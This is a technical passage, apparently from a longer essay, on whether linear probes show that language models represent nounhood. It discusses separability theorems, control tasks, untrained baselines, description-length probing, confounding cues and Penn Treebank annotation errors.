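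The theorem assumes general position, and related words can violate that assumption. In many static embeddings, the step from *goat* to *goats* is nearly the same as the step from *dog* to *dogs*. If the two steps were identical, the four words would form a parallelogram, and *goat* and *dogs* would have the same midpoint as *goats* and *dog*. No hyperplane could then separate the first pair from the second, however many dimensions the space had. Real vectors follow this pattern only approximately, so a separating hyperplane may exist, but it has to pass through a very narrow gap.

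Regularities like this reduce the number of separable labellings below the theorem's count, which is a maximum. Vectors that lie in a subspace of 100 dimensions behave like points in 100 dimensions, even if the model stores them with 768 coordinates. A large separable sample is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem's count implies. If a hyperplane divides 2,000 nouns from 3,000 other words in 768 dimensions, the number of weights cannot explain it, and the labels must be related to how the vectors are arranged.

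This argument requires 5,000 distinct points, but words recur in a text. With static embeddings, 10,000 occurrences of 500 word types give only 500 distinct points. If each type has one label, a probe can memorise the labels and then answer correctly whenever one of those words appears in the test set.

*The Lazy Encoder* (Bisazza and Tump, 2018) shows how large this effect can be in systems that translate from French. The systems' static embeddings had 1,000 coordinates, and Bisazza and Tump gave a meaningless label to a random half of the vocabulary. When the same words appeared in training and test sentences, a linear probe predicted the label with 86% accuracy. The probe had 1,001 weights, far too few to memorise the labels of all 30,000 words in the vocabulary. It had probably learnt the labels of the common words, which make up most of any text.

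They then split the vocabulary in half and drew training words from one half and test words from the other. With this split, probes on the static embeddings predicted gender, number and tense no better than the majority baseline, but probes on the hidden states still beat it.

A word's hidden states vary between occurrences but usually still identify the word. A thousand occurrences of *goat* therefore provide much less independent evidence about nouns than a thousand different nouns. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures this problem in a system that translates from Czech to English. The experimenters randomly split the training sentences into two halves and trained a part-of-speech probe on one half. They then compared the probe's results on seen test words, which occurred only in that half, with its results on unseen test words, which occurred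 only in the other half.

A linear probe trained on static embeddings from 50 sentences classified 98.5% of seen words and 74.3% of unseen words correctly. With 30,000 sentences, it classified 93.5% and 88.0% correctly. On the encoder's top-layer hidden states, the gap between seen and unseen words was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and disappeared with 30,000.

The comparison mostly concerns rare words. A word that occurs in ten training sentences has about one chance in a thousand of having all ten in the unused half. Common words such as *time* almost always appear in the used half, so the result provides little evidence about them. An experimenter can hold out common words too by splitting the vocabulary directly, as Bisazza and Tump did.

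### Shuffling the labels

Researchers also check a probe by retraining it on shuffled labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes such a check on models that take both images and text. Its main probes distinguished hidden states computed with the full image from those computed without it, with peak accuracy of 99% or more. For the check, the experimenters randomly split 1,000 hidden states computed with the image into two equal classes. The same kind of probe, trained on these classes, stayed near 50% accuracy on held-out examples and never exceeded 53% at any layer of three models.

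This rules out a procedure that would report high accuracy for any labels, such as one where test examples had leaked into the training data. It does not show how well the probe can fit random labels in training. The probe could not have fitted them perfectly in this experiment, because the experimenters first reduced each hidden state to 128 coordinates. That gave the probe 129 weights, enough to fit half of all labellings of 258 points, but each training set had 800 points.

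In a noun test, the result also depends on how the experimenter shuffles the labels. If every occurrence of a word gets its own random label, *goat* may be labelled a noun in one sentence and not in the next, so memorising words doesn't help the probe. The shuffled score will then be at chance even if memorisation explains the whole of the real score. Bisazza and Tump exposed the problem by giving every occurrence of a word the same meaningless label, and control tasks assign random labels in the same way. Holding out word types removes the problem, because the probe can't have memorised labels for words that weren't in its training data. Neither precaution excludes a correlate such as concreteness.

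### How often tagged text is separable

In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) test separability without a trained probe. Their program starts with each labelled vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters with the same label. It rejects a merger if the new cluster's convex hull would overlap that of a cluster with a different label. Two hulls don't overlap if some set of weights and a constant give every point in one cluster a score of at least 1 and every point in the other a score of at most −1. Checking whether such weights and a constant exist is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. If the program ends with one cluster for each label, the labels are separable.

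They applied this to five tasks and five models that produce contextual embeddings, and the training data were separable in 24 of the 25 combinations. The part-of-speech data had 16,860 training words and 17 tags, and four models ended with 17 clusters. The exception was the larger version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, which ended with 1,487. A linear classifier still labelled 99.97% of the training words correctly from its embeddings.

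Random labels on 16,860 independent points would almost never be linearly separable in 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Some of the words are repeats, so the number of independent points is smaller, but memorising word types cannot explain the whole result. With a static embedding, a single word that occurred with two different tags would make separation impossible, because the same point would belong to both convex hulls.

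However, the finding concerns pairs of tags, while a noun test compares nouns with everything else at once. If verbs lay at −1 on a line, nouns at 0 and adjectives at 1, each pair of classes would be separable, but no single threshold would divide the nouns from the other two. Separability also does not predict accuracy on new words. The best classifier Zhou and Srikumar tried reached 94.1% on test words for the smaller BERT and 89.5% for the larger one, and both models had separable training data. For the larger RoBERTa, whose training data were not separable, the best classifier reached 94.3%.

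### The class-means theorem

Separability is a poor standard for a whole distribution of words, because a small sample can be separable by chance and a single word on the wrong side can make a large sample inseparable. Linear availability requires only that some linear predictor do better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves exactly when this is possible and uses the result to remove properties from vectors.

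Let μ₁ be the average vector of the nouns and μ₀ the average vector of the other words. A linear predictor can achieve lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess if and only if μ₁ and μ₀ differ. If they are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any loss that is convex in the score.

To prove the second statement, suppose both averages equal μ, and let s(x) = w·x + b be the score of any linear probe. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average loss over the nouns is therefore at least the loss at their average score, which is w·μ₁ + b because the score is linear. The same holds for the other words with μ₀. If p is the proportion of nouns and ℓ the loss, then

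E[ℓ(s(X), Z)] ≥ p·ℓ(w·μ₁ + b, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(w·μ₀ + b, 0)

Since both averages equal μ, both scores on the right equal w·μ + b. The right-hand side is then the loss of a predictor that gives every word that score, so this constant predictor does at least as well as the probe.

To prove the converse, we start from the best constant guess, which has zero weights and gives every word the probability p of being a noun. There, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). If the averages differ, a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

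The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. In the exclusive-or example, both classes average to the centre of the square, so logistic regression has its lowest loss when all its weights are zero. Yet a line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant guess gets two.

A difference in averages is a much weaker condition than separability. If a hyperplane separates two sets, their averages lie on opposite sides of it, so the averages differ. But averages can also differ when the sets overlap almost completely. Suppose nouns and other words are equally common and their scores follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Nounhood is then linearly available, but the best threshold is right only 52% of the time.

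In a fixed vocabulary, almost any property has a direction along which words with the property differ on average from words without it, because two groups of words rarely have exactly the same average vector. Even a random division can produce a sizeable difference. Suppose 5,000 vectors have 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and are split at random into groups of 2,000 and 3,000. The expected squared distance between the group averages is 768 × (1/2,000 + 1/3,000) = 0.64, so the averages are typically about 0.8 standard deviations apart. New vectors with random labels would show no such gap along the same direction, so the size of a difference in averages has to be measured on words that were not used to find the direction.

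## What the probe learns and what the vectors supply

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a separation is not an accident of the sample. The third premise also requires that the separation come from the vectors the model learnt. Testing this requirement means checking whether the probe could have memorised the words and whether an untrained network would have done as well.

### Control tasks

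*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test of how much a probe can memorise. A control task keeps the same vectors, kind of probe and set of labels, but assigns the labels at random. For each word type, the experimenter draws one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags, with common tags more likely to be drawn, and gives that tag to every occurrence of the word. If *goat* gets the tag for adverbs, it is labelled an adverb in every sentence, while *goats* may be labelled a preposition.

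The control task's labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label during training. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever it gains by chance on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model that processes each sentence in both directions and produces two layers of hidden states above its static embeddings. They trained probes on the first of these layers, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. A linear probe predicted the real tags with 97.2% accuracy and the control tags with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which allows curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost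 equally well on the real tags, but the second could have reached nearly the same score by memorising.

Much of this capacity for memorising was unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags fell by a tenth of a point and selectivity rose to 16.6. A similar restriction on the linear probe raised its selectivity to 33.0. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe at the time, randomly switches off some of the numbers during training. It left the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity at 4.1.

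A probe's control score measures how much it can memorise, but not how much it did memorise on the real task, so selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from the vectors. When selectivity is low, a high accuracy is uninformative because the probe may or may not have memorised the labels. High selectivity is more useful, because a probe that can recall only 71.2% of arbitrary labels is unlikely to have reached 97.2% on the real task by recall alone.

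A linear probe that only identifies nouns has less capacity to fit arbitrary labels than one that assigns part-of-speech tags. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so a probe needs about 46,000 weights to choose among 45 tags but only 1,025 to pick out nouns. By Cover's count, the noun probe still has a 50% chance of fitting arbitrary labels for about 2,050 static vectors.

### Networks that have learnt nothing

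A year earlier, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs with LSTMs whose weights were all random. LSTMs read a text one word at a time and were standard before transformers. The probes predicted Penn Treebank tags and had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were not linear. The table gives their accuracy on static embeddings and on the first layer of hidden states, with the most-frequent-tag baseline in the last column. The trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

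| Probe's training data | Static, untrained | Static, trained | Hidden states, untrained | Hidden states, trained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the training data, the probe did almost as well on random static embeddings as on trained ones. A random vector still identifies its word, and the probe had enough examples to learn each word's usual tag. With 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the gap between trained and untrained static embeddings grew from 0.4 points to 10.6, and the gap between trained and untrained hidden states grew from 3.0 to 20.3. A probe that memorises tags needs an example of nearly every word, but a few hundred sentences can be enough to find something that the vectors of nouns already have in common.

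Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to name a word a few positions away from a given hidden state. Untrained networks beat every trained network at this task. The untrained networks' hidden states preserved the surrounding words better, and with enough examples the probe could memorise which combinations of words went with which tags.

The kind of training also matters. A network trained on the same 63 million sentences to reproduce its input reached 91.8% when the probe had all its data, less than the untrained network's 93.7%. With 1% of the probe's data, it reached 80.1%, ahead of the untrained network but far behind the language model. Training does not in itself make tags easy to read, and training to predict words made them much easier to read than training to copy words did.

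Hewitt and Liang ran a related comparison with linear probes. They fed ELMo's static embeddings into a randomly initialised network. A probe on the resulting hidden states reached 96.3% on the real tags, against 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer. Training this layer therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, because the probe on the untrained network was much better at the control task (75.7% against 65.2%). Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words, and that those on ELMo's second layer must rely more on something that training put there.

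Their baseline was partly trained. ELMo computes its static embeddings from the letters of each word, and that part of the model kept its trained weights. The 96.3% therefore shows how well a probe can do with trained word vectors and random mixing of context, which is a much stronger baseline than Zhang and Bowman's fully random network. Anyone comparing a model with an "untrained" version needs to know which weights the experimenter randomised.

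A clear lead over an untrained network is good evidence for the third premise, because the probe, data and architecture are the same and only the training differs. A tie is weak evidence against it, because two sets of vectors can support the same accuracy for different reasons, and mistakes in the labels leave little room for a lead when accuracy is already 96%. A lead also doesn't show which property the training made easier to read.

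### The information-theoretic objection

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that these experiments address the wrong question. Researchers often describe a probe as measuring how much information the vectors contain about a property. If "information" means mutual information, which Harding also uses, then a theorem answers that question without a probe.

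The theorem is the data-processing inequality. Let T be a word's tag, S the sentence and f any fixed procedure applied to the sentence. Then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S))

Processing a sentence can lose information about the tag but cannot add any, so BERT's vectors hold no more information about the tag than the sentence does. They almost certainly hold no less. There are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two different sentences will practically never produce identical vectors. In principle, one can therefore recover the sentence from the vectors, and with it all the information about the tag. For a model that reads from left to right, the same reasoning applies to the words up to the current one.

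The argument does not depend on BERT's training, because a random network that gives different sentences different vectors also preserves all the information about which words are nouns. Nearly any network's vectors therefore contain information about nounhood, so that cannot be what we learn from a successful probe.

Pimentel and colleagues argue against the usual preference for simple probes. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, they recommend the most accurate probe available because it gives the tightest estimate. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words. Choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They add that a word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb in real language but has the same label everywhere in a control task, so the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

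They tested this approach on eleven languages, training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits with no information about the word. Knowing only which word it was removed most of that uncertainty, leaving 0.64 bits. A static fastText embedding left 0.39 bits, and a hidden state from multilingual BERT left 0.23.

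BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, even though a hidden state from which one can recover the whole sentence also identifies the word and its static embedding, and so contains at least as much information. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the probe had only 37,769 training words, too few to learn how to extract the information. So even the best probes measured how hard the information was to extract as well as how much there was.

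### Information that a simple predictor can use

The natural reply is that a model makes information about nouns easier to extract rather than creating it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers had this in mind, but object that nobody had defined ease of extraction, except possibly Xu and colleagues in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020).

That theory measures information relative to a chosen class of predictors V. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that a constant guess can achieve on the noun label Z, and H_V(Z | h) the lowest that any predictor in V can achieve by using the vector h. The usable information is the difference:

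I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors, V-information is above zero exactly when nounhood is linearly available.

Usable information can increase with processing. For example, if the four corners of a square have exclusive-or labels, both classes have the same average, so by the class-means theorem linear predictors can use 0 bits. If a network adds the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, the label becomes a weighted sum of the three coordinates, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and linear predictors can use the full 1 bit. The network added no information in the ordinary sense, but it made the label available to a linear probe, which it was not in the input. The objection therefore does not refute the claim that a model's training made nounhood more linearly available, provided the researcher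 can justify the choice of linear predictors.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction differently. They imagine two people who both have the vectors. One also has the labels and wants to send them to the other using as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But the receiver has no probe to begin with, so the message must also include the bits the receiver needs to get one.

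In the simpler of the two methods, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They repeat this until all the labels have been sent.

Suppose there are 1,000 different words, each either a noun or not. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on them encodes the next 100 labels at 0.6 bits each, and later probes encode the next 200 at 0.4 bits and the remaining 600 at 0.2 bits, the total is 100 + 60 + 80 + 120 = 360 bits. With random labels, no probe could predict a new word's label, so the message would take about 1,000 bits. The message is shorter when a probe can learn quickly from the vectors. Zhang and Bowman measured how quickly probes learn by shrinking the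 training set.

The other method sends the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The two methods gave similar results on ELMo. The table shows the block method's accuracies and message lengths for the tags and control task described above, using probes with two hidden layers. Without any prediction, the message would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control |
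|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the static embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the meaningless tags than on the real ones, because only the real tags vary with context. The message for the meaningless tags was still nearly twice as long as the one for the real tags. In the second method, training also removed units that the probe did not need. With vectors from the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the meaningless tags.

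Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the experimenter's choices. Across ten versions of the probe on the static embeddings, accuracy was higher for the control task than for the real tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the static embeddings with random ones and repeated the test on a larger set of sentences. The tags took 462 kilobits to encode given the static embeddings, 294 given the random layers and 192 given the trained first layer. Of the 270 kilobits that context saved, random mixing of neighbouring words accounted for 168 and training for the other 102. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the trained layer (97.8%) than with the random layers (95.7%).

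These totals depend on the amount of data and the form of the probe, so they are meaningful only when compared with others from the same experiment. They also measure how hard the property is for a probe to extract, not how hard it is for the model's own next layer.

### When the control score depends on the vectors

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by resetting all the weights of GPT-2 to random values. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed the same, but it fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. A probe can memorise a word's label only if it can recognise the word from its vector, and this is easier with some vectors than with others.

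A difference in selectivity between two probes trained on the same vectors reflects the probes, but a difference between layers is harder to interpret. With the same type of probe, a more selective layer may have clearer part-of-speech information or may only make words harder to identify. The linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 5.4 points more selective than the one on the first layer, but its accuracy on real tags was 0.6 points lower. The whole gain came from a 6.0-point fall in accuracy on the control task, so it gives no reason to think that the second layer separates nouns any better.

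The two kinds of control can give conflicting results. *Probing via Prompting* replaces the probe with 200 trained vectors placed before the input, and GPT-2 itself outputs the label. On real tags, the method reached 94.3% with the trained model and 13.1% with the random one, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. By that standard, it learns almost nothing on its own. But it scored 74.5% on the control task with the trained model, making it less selective than either probe. Testing with the random model shows how much the method depends on GPT-2's training, and the control task shows how well it can memorise using that training, so a good result on one cannot replace the other.

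### Results on more recent models

ELMo and BERT date from 2018, so as facts about language models, the figures above are mainly of historical interest. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied the same method to 25 models, ranging from BERT to open models of 2024 with about 8 billion weights. They tested two properties related to part of speech, a word's lexeme (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense), but not part of speech itself. About half of the English words in their data were nouns.

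The table shows linear probes for English inflection in the smaller BERT and Llama-3-8B at five layers, from the lowest to the last.

| | Lowest | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| BERT, selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama, accuracy | 91.2% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama, selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |

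At Llama's lowest layer, a probe that predicted inflection with 91.2% accuracy also predicted random labels with 87.1% accuracy. This is probably because Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, compared with BERT's 768, and each additional coordinate makes arbitrary labels easier to separate. The accuracy at that layer is therefore almost no evidence that the vectors supply the distinction. A quarter of the way up the model, accuracy on random labels had fallen to 45.5% while accuracy on inflection had risen, so memorisation cannot explain the result there.

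Adding a hidden layer of 64 units usually made the probe better at memorising but little better at identifying inflection. Halfway up BERT, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered selectivity from 55.6 to 41.6. Selectivity rose in some models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it went from 58.9 to 64.7 at the same depth.

The results for lexemes were different. In Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% at the lowest layer to 74.9% at the last, and its selectivity never exceeded 15 points. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity as a sign that the high early accuracy rests on surface correlations. But selectivity could also be low because of the task itself. Matching *walked* to *walk* mostly requires recognising the word, which the control task also tests, so the two scores can hardly differ much even if the vectors identify lexemes perfectly.

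In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) come closest to a noun test on a model of this kind. For each Universal Dependencies tag, they trained a linear probe to distinguish that tag from all the others in Llama-3-8B. Among the classes that readily admit new words, nouns and verbs were the easiest to recognise. As a control, they gave each word type a random tag, and they concluded from the results that memorisation could not explain the probes' performance. The control was essential because each probe had 130,246 weights available, although a penalty during training pushed most of them to zero.

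Bondielli and colleagues applied those weights to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. This conversion is not linear, so a probe that succeeds on the converted vectors does not by itself show that a single direction in the original hidden states separates the nouns.

Comparing a model with an early, nearly untrained version of itself provides a further check. Li and Subramani found that inflection was easy to predict in the earliest saved version of Pythia-6.9B, after one training step, and that accuracy barely changed afterwards. Selectivity, however, rose quickly over the first few saved versions. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the model had nothing left to learn about inflection after its first step.

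*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports a similar effect late in a model's development. After further training, linear probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives generally became more accurate in later layers, including in comparison models whose training material did not emphasise parts of speech.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tried to connect such changes to the training process. They followed two smaller Pythia models through 19 stages, from step 1 to step 143,000, and trained a part-of-speech probe and a control probe at each stage. The weights of a probe that distinguishes many tags span a set of directions. At each stage, they calculated how sensitive the model's next-word prediction error was to small changes in the hidden state, and what share of that sensitivity lay along the probe's directions.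 They divided this share by the share that the same number of random directions would capture, took the logarithm, and subtracted the corresponding figure for the control probe.

Over the first 32 steps, the result was close to zero for most of the properties studied. For parts of speech in the larger model, it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed positive. The first peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for nine of the twelve properties in the larger model and eleven in the smaller one. An untrained baseline shows only that training made a difference, whereas this result suggests how, with word prediction becoming sensitive to these directions before the properties became easier to read from them. The evidence is still about timing, and because a new probe finds the directions at every stage, an early peak may partly reflect how well the probe could find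 them.

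## Nouns or something that goes with them

Even when the learned vectors explain a probe's success, the fourth premise still requires that the separation depend on whether a word is a noun, not on a property that nouns often have. English nouns differ from other words in many ways that could produce a similar separation.

### Cues that accompany nouns

The table lists six cues that could carry a probe, each with a comparison that would separate it from nounhood.

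| Cue | Why it predicts noun labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The commonest English words, such as *of* and *and*, are not nouns | Nouns and verbs of equal frequency |
| Capital letters | Names have them | A model that receives all text in lower case |
| Endings | Most words in *-tion* or *-ness* are nouns | Nouns without such an ending (*goat*) and verbs with one (*to mention*) |
| A preceding *the* | Nouns often follow it | Adjectives after *the* (*the tall goat*) and nouns without it (*goats eat*) |
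| Concreteness | Nouns name most visible things | Abstract nouns (*advantage*) and concrete verbs (*kick*) |
| Word identity | Most words nearly always have the same tag | One word in both classes (*a run*, *they run*) |

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of test words. Suppose 80% of nouns name concrete things and 80% of other words do not. A probe that tracked only concreteness would score 80% on ordinary words, 50% on a set where half the words in each class were concrete, and 0% on a set of abstract nouns and concrete verbs. A probe that tracked nounhood should do about equally well on all three sets.

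An experimenter can also reverse the correlation in the training data. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for a different property, whether a sentence is grammatical. Language models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, so a probe might succeed by detecting probable sentences. Li and Kim therefore trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learnt to detect probability should then have failed on new sentences. Across 25 models, average accuracy was never more than 3.2 points lower than with ordinary training data.

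Their probes used the direction θ from the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences to the average vector of the grammatical ones. This made it possible to subtract a correlate. If φ is the corresponding direction for another property, such as plausibility, then

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

is the part of θ at right angles to φ. Subtracting directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties hardly changed the results. When Li and Kim instead subtracted the average of 26 other grammaticality directions, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences, which shows that the subtraction can remove a shared signal.

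In a noun test, θ would run from the average of the other words to the average noun, and φ from abstract words to concrete ones. The experimenter should compute φ from nouns alone. Otherwise the concrete group would contain a larger share of nouns than the abstract group, and subtracting φ would also remove some of the noun direction.

### "Run" as a noun and a verb

A probe that relies on word identity must give *run* the same label in *a long run* and *they run*, so words with several part-of-speech tags are a useful test for hidden states. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied this test to BERT, using words that occur with at least three tags in the Penn Treebank.

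The study measured linear separability with "manifold capacity" rather than a trained part-of-speech probe. It treated all the vectors with one tag as a single object, called a manifold. Manifold capacity is the number of manifolds per coordinate at which half of all ways of dividing them into two groups are linearly separable. It extends Cover's capacity from single points to whole categories.

For a random sample of tagged words, capacity fell from BERT's lower layers to its upper ones, but for words with at least three tags it rose, most strongly in the middle layers. This difference makes sense if most words' tags are easy to infer from the word alone, because context then adds little information about the tag and makes the word harder to recognise. For an ambiguous word, the tag can be inferred only from context. Word identity cannot explain the rise, because words are easiest to identify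 at the lowest layer.

The experimenters also replaced words with BERT's mask token, which marks a gap for the model to fill. Part-of-speech capacity then rose across the layers even for the random sample. The hidden state at a gap cannot reflect the missing word's spelling, capital letter or identity, so masking rules out these cues. But it instead reflects the kind of word BERT predicts, which may differ from the kind that was there.

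Either result could reflect a preceding article rather than the noun itself, because context distinguishes the two uses of *run*, and that context can include an article. A further test would be whether a probe labels *runs* as a noun in *runs are tiring*, where there is no article, and *run* as a verb in *the goats run*, where there is one. Manifold capacity is also measured across 33 tags together, so it could rise even if nouns became no easier to separate from other words.

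### Gerunds, noun modifiers and names

Other hard cases raise doubts about the labels as well as the probe. *Singing* is a noun in *she enjoys loud singing*, where an adjective modifies it, and a verb in *she enjoys singing loudly*, where an adverb does. In *she enjoys singing*, it could be either. Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* lists such gerunds among the cases where linguists have tests for the two classes but the sentence often doesn't provide enough evidence to apply them. A probe score near zero would be reasonable for this sentence, but if annotators chose between the labels at random, the test would count half of such answers as mistakes.

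Nouns that modify other nouns cause a similar problem. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten probes with a hidden layer on ELMo, then compared their errors. The hidden layer helped most in telling nouns from adjectives within phrases. In *rental equipment*, for example, the Penn Treebank labels *rental* as an adjective, but the linear probes classified it as a noun.

This error could mean that the linear probes relied too much on word identity, since *rental* is a noun in *a car rental*. It could also mean that the label is wrong. English freely puts one noun before another, as in *goat cheese*, and *rental*, like *goat*, cannot follow *very*. That test is not decisive, because *medical* cannot follow *very* either and is clearly an adjective. Until we know whether *rental* is a noun or an adjective here, we can learn little from the error about what the direction tracks.

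The pattern was reversed for names. The probes with a hidden layer often labelled words such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, which the treebank tags as singular, as plural proper nouns. The linear probes did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the more flexible probes detected separately that the word had a plural ending and that it was part of a name, then combined the two. They warn that such probes may therefore be less faithful to the model. But Manning found that annotators tagged plural-looking words inside singular names as plural about three-quarters of the time. The flexible probes may therefore have learnt the annotators' usual practice and been marked wrong where the annotators departed from it.

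These errors would disappear from a noun test that counts singular and plural proper nouns together. Words like *United* in *United Airlines* would remain a problem. Annotators overwhelmingly tag *United* as a proper noun there because it belongs to a name, although elsewhere it is an adjective. The capital letter is a misleading cue, but it also marks the convention annotators followed when assigning the label.

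### How annotation errors limit accuracy

Manning thinks the usual figure of 97% for human performance on English tagging comes from a note in an early release of the Penn Treebank that estimated the error rate at about 3%. In an early experiment, two annotators who tagged the same text from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of words. When they instead corrected the output of an automatic tagger, as the treebank's annotators did, they disagreed on 4.1%. Part of that drop probably occurred because both annotators accepted the tagger's choices.

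Label errors lower even a perfect probe's score. Let *a* be the share of words a probe gets right and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. In a two-class test with independent mistakes, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term appears because the probe is scored as correct when it and the label are both wrong. If 3% of labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 97% and a probe that is correct on 98% of words scores 95.1%. Differences of a point or two near this ceiling are therefore hard to interpret. A noun test has a somewhat higher ceiling than full tagging because labels that confuse a past tense with a participle do not affect it.

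However, mistakes are often not independent. Manning examined 100 errors by a tagger that was right 97.3% of the time. In 15.5% of them the treebank's label was plainly wrong, and in another 28% the treebank was inconsistent or had no rule for the case. An earlier researcher had found that for some common words, such as *about*, the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the tag.

Manning then wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct the labels. Correcting both the training and the development data raised accuracy from 97.28% to 97.75%. Correcting only the training data lowered it to 97.21%, because the tagger could no longer learn the inconsistencies that remained in the development data. A probe can also gain accuracy by learning annotators' habits. *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, by Dickinson and Meurers, describes a way to find inconsistencies automatically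 by looking for word sequences that recur in the corpus with different tags.

Bad labels don't explain every failure. Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova collected sentences from Wiktionary, each with one tagged word, and kept those that at least one of four standard taggers got wrong. The taggers often failed on straightforward cases. Because of this selection, the set can't be used to estimate how often taggers fail, but it provides examples that are hard for taggers and have hand-checked labels.

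Some words may have no correct label. In the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* texts, annotators tagged *worth* as an adjective 65 times, a noun 39 times and a preposition 10 times. It is clearly a noun in *net worth*, but Manning argues that in *worth the price* it has some properties of an adjective and some of a preposition, so any single tag is a convention. If word classes have no sharp boundaries, a continuous score may describe words better than the yes-or-no labels used to train the probe.

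### Nouns from word order alone

All these comparisons assume that being a noun is something more than having the cues. That assumption is disputable for distributional cues, meaning the positions in which a word occurs. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) showed that a network can learn to separate nouns from verbs using position alone.

Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*, from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as a one-hot vector, so the input contained no endings, articles, capital letters or meanings. The network learnt to predict the next word from the current word and its previous state. Elman then averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages into a tree by similarity. The tree's main division was between nouns and verbs, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate.

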